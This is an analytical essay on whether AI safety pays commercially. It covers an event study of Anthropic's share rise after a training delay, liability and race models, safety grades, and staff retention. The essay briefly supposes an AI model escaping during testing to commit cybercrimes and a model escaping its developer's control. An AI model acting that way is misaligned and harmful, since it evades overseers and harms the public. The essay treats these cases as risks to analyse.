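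The shares opened about 7% higher and ended the day up 15.9%. Fortune's headline linked the rise to the delay. On its face, this looks like the missing evidence that investors reward care, because Anthropic had visibly taken a costly precaution and its market value rose by more than $190 billion in a day.

Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, which gives five daily returns instead of the usual 120 or more. In the table, prices without cents are estimates based on reported percentage changes.

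| Date | Closing price | Anthropic's return | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | – | – |
| 20 November | about $89 | −8.5% | – |
| 23 November | about $88 | −1.5% | – |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% | – |
| 25 November | about $83 | +1.1% | – |
| 27 November | about $92 | +11.0% | +2.31% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | +1.45% |
| 1 December | about $111 | about +4% | – |
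| 2 December | $111.78 | about +1% | −0.45% |
| 3 December | about $121 | +8.3% | – |

The closing price on 24 November comes from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The returns for 27 and 30 November come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) and *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Those for 2 and 3 December come from 东方财富网's *美股收盘：道指日线七连涨 Anthropic再创收盘新高* (2026) and 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026).

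The five returns before the announcement average −0.9%. Subtracting this average from each of them gives their standard deviation:

√[((−7.6)² + (−0.6)² + (−5.6)² + 2.0² + 11.9²) ÷ 4] = 7.7

or 7.7% a day, about five times Facebook's daily figure in early 2018.

Five days are too few to estimate how strongly the shares respond to the market. If the shares move one for one with the Nasdaq Composite, the abnormal return on 30 November was 15.9% − 1.45% = 14.4%. If they move three times as much as the index, the abnormal return was about 11.5%.

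With only five returns, as with the five banks, the test statistic has to reach about 2.8. The calculation also has to allow for uncertainty in the average, so the abnormal return would need to be about 23%. Adding the three returns after the announcement lowers this threshold, but the announcement may have affected those returns too.

Option prices provide another estimate, because an option costs more when traders expect the share price to move a lot. Inquisitr reported that on 24 November options on Anthropic implied an annual volatility of 96%. Dividing that by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a daily volatility of 6.0%.

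| Source of the volatility estimate | Standard deviation | Abnormal return needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Five returns before the announcement | 7.7% | 23% |
| The same five and the three after it | 6.7% | 17% |
| Option prices | 6.0% | 12% |

A 14.4% rise is significant only under the estimate from option prices, and an 11.5% rise is not significant under any of the estimates. The first two standard deviations are probably somewhat too high because they include market-wide movements.

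The 7% rise at the opening is even less remarkable. If the daily standard deviation is 6.0%, the shares will move at least 7%, up or down, on about one day in four. On 4 December they fell nearly 8% in five minutes. 第一财经's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026) reports a price of $123.93 at 9:42 in New York, and 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) reports $114.44 at 9:47.

### Encryption rumours and other news

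Even if the rise on 30 November was too large to be chance, investors had other reasons to buy the shares that day. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to break the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages. AiSeek cites a New York Post report that investors were expecting Anthropic to announce such a discovery.

Part of the rumour was true. On 30 November a public repository showed four new papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the newest encryption, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic said an internal Claude research model had discovered the results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare said the work was theoretical and did not affect encryption in use. But a model that can make discoveries in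 cryptography is valuable, and the news could have raised Anthropic's shares whether or not the company had delayed anything.

Other prices that day are consistent with this explanation. Shares in companies connected with cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, fell while the rest of the market rose. These shares are volatile and could have fallen for other reasons, but a delay in training Claude would not obviously make them fall.

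The timing of the gains also suggests that the delay was not their main cause. Anthropic's shares rose 11% on Friday 27 November, before Amodei announced anything, while the Nasdaq rose 2.3%. More than half of Monday's rise came after the market opened, when traders already knew about the delay. Some may have needed a few hours to decide what it meant, but traders were also still receiving news about encryption. The analyst Dan Ives also published a note that day forecasting a price of $120 by the end of the year and citing Anthropic's fast revenue growth.

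Under the rule that Armour and colleagues applied to the British sanctions, a researcher would have to drop this event from a sample. A longer event window would make the problem worse because it would include other news. On 2 December Anthropic and seven other technology companies called for faster adoption of encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and American agencies said that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. By 4 December Nasdaq had also announced that Anthropic would join its index of 100 large companies, which requires funds that track the index to buy the shares.

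Premarket trading might provide a slightly better test. If the price had jumped within a minute or two of Amodei's announcement, the delay would be the likely cause of that part of the rise. Even then, investors would have been reacting to the whole post, which also covered staffing and new laws.

### What investors might have been pricing

If the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, and investors discounted them at 10% a year, the shares would be worth about 1.2% less, a loss of $14 billion on a market value of about $1.2 trillion. Anthropic could lose more than that if customers moved to a rival's newer model and stayed there. But a 1.2% effect would be too small to detect in a share price that moves by 6% on an ordinary day, so the rise doesn't show that investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic nothing.

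Investors may have thought that the delay made a disaster less likely, but this would justify the whole opening rise only if they believed the reduction in risk was quite extreme. The delay and the measures announced with it would have to cut the chance of a disaster by about seven percentage points if a disaster would destroy all of Anthropic's value, or by about 14 points if it would destroy half. Investors could have made a smaller adjustment of this kind, worth perhaps a few billion dollars, which would be too small to detect.

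Investors may also have taken the delay as a sign of strength. A developer that says it needs better security before training its next model implies that the model will be worth stealing, and a company that feels able to wait six weeks may not be worried about its competitors. On this view, investors rewarded Anthropic for having powerful technology, much as they had punished Google when Bard made its AI look weak. The encryption rumours would have strengthened this belief.

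The new laws Amodei proposed could also have mattered. He asked for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait. If Congress imposed the longer wait on every developer, Anthropic would fall less far behind its rivals than if it waited alone. An investor who expected such a law might therefore welcome the announcement but dislike any delay that applied only to Anthropic.

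The cost of the precautions is also unclear. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. If 150 people cost the company $2 million a year each, the total would be $300 million, less than 0.5% of annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. The larger loss is whatever those people would otherwise have added to the next Claude, which only Anthropic can estimate.

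More trading days will show more clearly how Anthropic's shares normally move, but they won't make one announcement much more informative. If a six-week delay lowers the share price by 1.2% and the daily standard deviation stays at 6%, a researcher would need about 100 separate delays to have an even chance of detecting the effect.

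## Whether the findings carry over to frontier AI

We can't tell from Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market whether safety pays off financially for a frontier developer. The older cases are more useful if we know which of them a frontier developer resembles.

| Case | People harmed | Could buyers see the risk? | Could they switch? | Who imposed the cost | Size and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
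| Facebook and Cambridge Analytica | Users, who pay nothing | No | With difficulty | Investors, then the FTC | Shares down 6.8% in a day, at a record four months later; $5 billion penalty |
| Average data breach | Mostly customers | Rarely | Varies | Investors | Under 1% over three days; later effect disputed |
| Volkswagen's emissions fraud | The public and car buyers | No | Easily | Courts and regulators | More than €30 billion over several years; record sales in 2016 |
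| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers | Only after the second crash | Hardly | Regulators and airlines | Probably well over $20 billion; 20-month grounding |
| Cruise | A pedestrian | No | Easily | California, then GM | GM stopped funding it after 14 months |
| Bard's error | Nobody | Yes | Easily | Investors | About $100 billion in a day; recovery in two months |
| ChatGPT and the Pentagon | Strangers, if anyone | Partly | Easily | Some users | Uninstalls at three times the usual rate for four days; user numbers kept growing |
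| Grok's images | People in the pictures | Yes | Easily | Governments | Three countries blocked it for up to about three weeks |

Most of the large and lasting costs came from officials who could stop a product, or from courts and contracts that made the company pay. Customers seldom did as much damage by leaving. The main exception is the American car buyers who avoided other German makes after Volkswagen's fraud. The Bard case is different because investors sold Alphabet's shares over a weak product that had hurt nobody.

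These are famous cases, so they show how a failure can become expensive but not how often it does. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem, since it studies well-documented disputes. In the 43 cases it covers, people challenged an AI system, and the outcome depended on, among other things, how tangible the harm was, how much publicity it got, whether there was an alternative to the system, and whether anyone could enforce a decision. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, has not complied with European privacy fines, and it has no offices or assets in the EU to seize.

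### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts AI accidents by who suffers and how bad they are. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the subject. His examples include:

| | Customers suffer | Other people suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a chatbot's bad advice | A model reproduces an author's copyrighted text |
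| Rare, with damage above $100 million | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a major platform | A model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes |

Market pressure should be most effective against the bad advice and least effective against the model's escape. The developer has not released the escaped model, so there are no buyers to complain about it. The British fines and the pollution cases suggest that investors would then react to the legal costs and little else.

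Individual customers have very little reason to pay to prevent a catastrophe, even though it could harm them too. If a bank moves a $10 million contract to a more careful developer, it bears the whole cost of the move and barely changes the chance of a disaster.

### Reliability that buyers notice and disasters they don't

Trout argues that competition already pushes developers to make their models reliable. Businesses hesitate to use a model that invents facts, so whoever fixes the problem will win customers. He doesn't expect competition to push developers to prevent rare catastrophes, because preventing one doesn't reliably give a developer an advantage over its rivals.

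The difference depends partly on how much buyers can observe. Suppose a company gives a model a million tasks a month. If one model fails at 2% of them and another at 1%, the company will see 20,000 or 10,000 failures, depending on the model, and will know within days which is better. Now suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance. After five years, there is still a 95% chance that neither has caused one, in which case their records will look the same. The more dangerous developer would take 69 years to reach an even chance of a first catastrophe.

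Some safety work helps prevent both everyday problems and catastrophes. A model that resists a fraudster's hidden instructions is more useful to a bank and also harder to turn against the public. If most work that prevents catastrophes were of this kind, customers would already be paying for it, but Trout thinks they are not. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer respondents said it should have "much more" priority when the examples of such research included everyday problems like biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that the catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. The survey is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion is consistent with developers' incentives.

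### Safety grades and commercial success

Buyers can compare developers using published grades. The best known are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. The institute says it wants to put reputational pressure on the companies.

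The table shows the three leaders' July grades alongside two measures of commercial success. "Existential safety" grades companies' preparation for controlling much more powerful AI. The user numbers are from Sensor Tower, and the last column is from a survey of companies that use AI agents, reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026).

| | Overall grade | Existential safety | Monthly users, end of May | Companies' main agent platform, August |
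|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 245 million | 11% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | more than 1.1 billion | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 662 million | 24% |

Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Across all nine companies, the best-graded include some of the most successful. But among the top three, the company with the best grade has the fewest users and is least often used as a main platform.

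Other measures favour Anthropic. Menlo Ventures put it ahead of OpenAI in corporate use in 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* described it as leading the AI race, largely because it focused early on corporate customers. Axios also thought that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to value it less. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) put Google first, with 68% of companies using Google Cloud or Gemini, against 41% for OpenAI, but Google's figure may include companies that use Google Cloud and not Gemini.

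When Anthropic listed, it was worth nearly as much as Meta, according to the BBC, as cited in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Meta has a much lower safety grade, but it earns its money from advertising, so the comparison is a weak test of what safety is worth. There are only nine graded companies, and they differ in size, country and age, so no pattern in their grades could show that safety caused success. As with responsibility ratings, success may also have funded the work that earned the good grades.

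A better test would track sales after a grade changes. Five grades changed between the winter and summer editions. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D−, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+. Any effect on sales would probably be tiny compared with the effect of a new model, and five changes are too few to detect it.

The grades in the AI Safety Index are also of little use to corporate buyers, because they don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). Direct tests of models may help more. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how safely leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open models doing worst. Buyers could use such results as car buyers use crash ratings. But these tests don't show how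 well a developer guards its models against theft, or whether it would delay a release that looked dangerous.

### The cost of switching models

Changing AI suppliers is much easier than changing aircraft suppliers, though harder than it looks. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model inside a working application. Of those companies, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering and 36% needed more than a month, while only 13% found it almost effortless. Some may only have moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Companies that expected the most trouble may not have tried at all, so switching could typically be harder than it was for the companies that did it.

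Even so, the cost of switching models is modest. If two engineers spend five weeks on it and each costs $5,000 a week, the company pays $50,000. A company that spends $1 million a year on a model would recover the $50,000 in six months by switching to one that did the same work for 10% less.

Consumers can switch AI providers in minutes. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Egan, Russel, Shi and Yao studied American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and found that subscribers often switch or cancel.

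Customers could quickly punish a careless developer by leaving, which airlines could not do to Boeing. But they can leave a careful developer just as quickly when a rival releases a better model, as some seem to have done to Anthropic in the third quarter. Easy switching amplifies the effect of buyers' existing priorities, which so far have mostly been performance and price.

### Whether one accident would hurt every developer

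Trout compares a possible AI disaster to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, and expects such a disaster to damage the whole AI industry's reputation. Corporate buyers struggle to predict what a model will do once they rely on it, so they may judge all suppliers by the worst one. A developer that takes fewer precautions can then benefit from the other developers' good reputations.

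Recent AI scandals haven't spread in this way. Grok's images did not visibly reduce demand for other chatbots, presumably because people blamed xAI's choices rather than the technology. The damage would be more likely to spread if a model escaped its developer's control, since the leading developers train their models in broadly similar ways. Officials might restrict all of these models until they understood the cause, as they grounded every 737 MAX. A careless developer's rivals therefore can't count on gaining its customers after a catastrophe, though they might well gain them after a smaller failure.

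Like the German carmakers, developers that share a reputation have more reason to want common rules than to spend money alone.

### A company can't lose more than it is worth

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, so the threat of a lawsuit gives him too little reason to be careful. Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. In general,

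expected penalty = chance of accident × the smaller of the harm and the company's worth

The company value at stake is large for a frontier developer. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, including shares it has yet to issue. According to Trout, investors valued it at about $60 billion in the spring of 2025.

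Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the law makes the developer pay for all the harm it causes. The table shows what the precaution is worth each year.

| Harm from the accident | To society | To owners of a $60 billion developer | To owners of a $1.5 trillion developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
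| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $60 million | $1.5 billion |

The owners' interests match society's in preventing the $20 billion accident. Growth has narrowed the gap between their interests for the $10 trillion accident, which might be a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. But the larger developer's owners would still gain only 15% of what society would from preventing it, and they would lose money on the precaution if it cost $2.5 billion a year.

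Shavell showed that the problem is less severe when a company is liable only if it was negligent, because taking proper care then removes its liability altogether. The $1.5 trillion developer starts with an expected penalty of 0.2% × $1.5 trillion = $3 billion a year. If the precaution counts as proper care, taking it saves the owners all $3 billion, which is more than its $2.5 billion cost. The $60 billion developer would save only $120 million, so it would still skip the precaution. The negligence rule helps only if a court can say what proper care is, which is difficult for a technology that changes every few months.

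Victims of an accident might collect much less than Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. Most of that valuation reflects profits that investors expect in future, and an accident could eliminate them. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules, owes $6.2 billion and has signed deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing. If Anthropic went bankrupt, some of its computing suppliers would compete with the victims for its money. Trout estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, so compulsory insurance would not make up the difference.

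Trout himself thinks other incentives matter more. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. In his view, they are much more worried about losing the race.

### When speed is worth more than care

The standard model of such a race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several developers compete to build a transformative AI. Each has a level of capability, which is partly luck, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down:

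score = capability − safety

The developer with the highest score wins, and its AI then works with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 1, a developer considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two developers and e = 1, neither developer knows its own capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both choose the same level of safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one then cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, and winning instead of the rival is worth s to it. But its AI also becomes one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which matters only in the half of cases where it wins.

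| Safety level of both | Gain from speed | Loss from less care | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | Cut safety |
| 0.5 | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | Stay |
| 0.3 | 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | Add safety |

Both developers end up at 0.5, with a 50% chance of disaster, although both would prefer to be at 1. The pull towards speed is strongest when everyone is careful, because a careful rival will probably succeed if it wins. With n developers and capability between 0 and μ, the general result is

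s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or 1 if that is smaller. Five developers with the same e and μ would choose 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If two developers minded losing only half as much, they would choose full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues left customers out of their model, but they are easy to add. Suppose buyers prefer the safer developer, and the extra revenue lets it make up a fifth of the speed it loses to precautions. Precautions then slow it only 0.8 times as much, so both developers choose a safety level, s, of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, which lowers the chance of disaster to 37.5%. If the revenue made up half of the lost speed, both would choose full safety. A reputation for safety can therefore reduce the risk substantially without making up all the lost speed. But this works only if buyers can see s, and for catastrophic risks they mostly can't.

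The model assumes a single prize with one winner, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have large businesses today, so its percentages are not forecasts. Trout would reply that the companies' leaders talk as if there were a single prize, and act on that belief whether or not it is true.

Later models differ on some details. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is lowest when developers know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. In the example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once both know who is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found instead that hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to hold back together, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In their model, the companies choose how fast to advance over time, so each presumably needs to check that the other is keeping to the pace. Frontier developers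 release new models every few months and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems nearer to their situation.

The basic mechanism has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and found that falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. People playing a game have far less at stake than a company's directors, but a start-up that needs investors' money every year has good reason to fear falling behind.

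### Whether a careful leader raises the standard for others

Anthropic's founders argued that a careful company that stays at the frontier can show that precautions are practical, and that its rivals will have to copy those precautions to keep customers and staff. They called this a "race to the top".

Some of the history fits. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied precautions to how dangerous its models became. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, followed by Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta and xAI in February 2025. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, agrees that OpenAI's and Google's frameworks resemble Anthropic's but doubts that Anthropic caused this, since all of them faced similar pressure from governments. The dates also support this view. Britain asked developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in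 November 2023. At another summit in May 2024, many developers, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in February 2025.

Anthropic may still have made the governments' job easier, because officials could point to a safety framework that a leading company had already adopted. In 2025, with Anthropic's support, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish such frameworks. This is probably the best case for the race to the top, though any influence came through legislation rather than customers.

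The frameworks' content is less encouraging. The Future of Life Institute found that they sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making the promise depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from this that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it.

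In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. If customers had been rewarding these promises, the companies would have had a commercial reason to keep them. Developers seem to have copied the precautions that were easy to adopt, such as publishing a document, and abandoned the one that could have let a rival overtake them.

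### Hiring and retention

Researchers can judge a developer's safety better than customers can, and in California, where many of them work, employers can't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. If researchers prefer to work for careful companies, a developer could gain from caution even when no buyer notices it.

Anthropic began when Amodei and other researchers left OpenAI. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had a two-year retention rate of 80%, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. At those retention rates, Anthropic would lose 130 fewer people than OpenAI over two years for every 1,000 hired. If replacing each person cost $1 million, Anthropic would save $130 million, and a few exceptional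 researchers could be worth much more than that.

But people also stay where their shares are rising. Anthropic's value grew about 25-fold between the spring of 2025 and its listing, and anyone who left early risked giving up part of that gain. Google DeepMind had a lower safety grade, but its retention rate was almost as high as Anthropic's. The figures also predate the dropped pledge and this year's criticism of Anthropic by safety researchers.

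Staff don't always push for caution, either. The OpenAI employees who threatened to resign in 2023 wanted Altman back, and he returned within days. In 2018, protests by Google employees did lead the company to let a Pentagon contract called Project Maven lapse, but the Pentagon now uses Google's Gemini.
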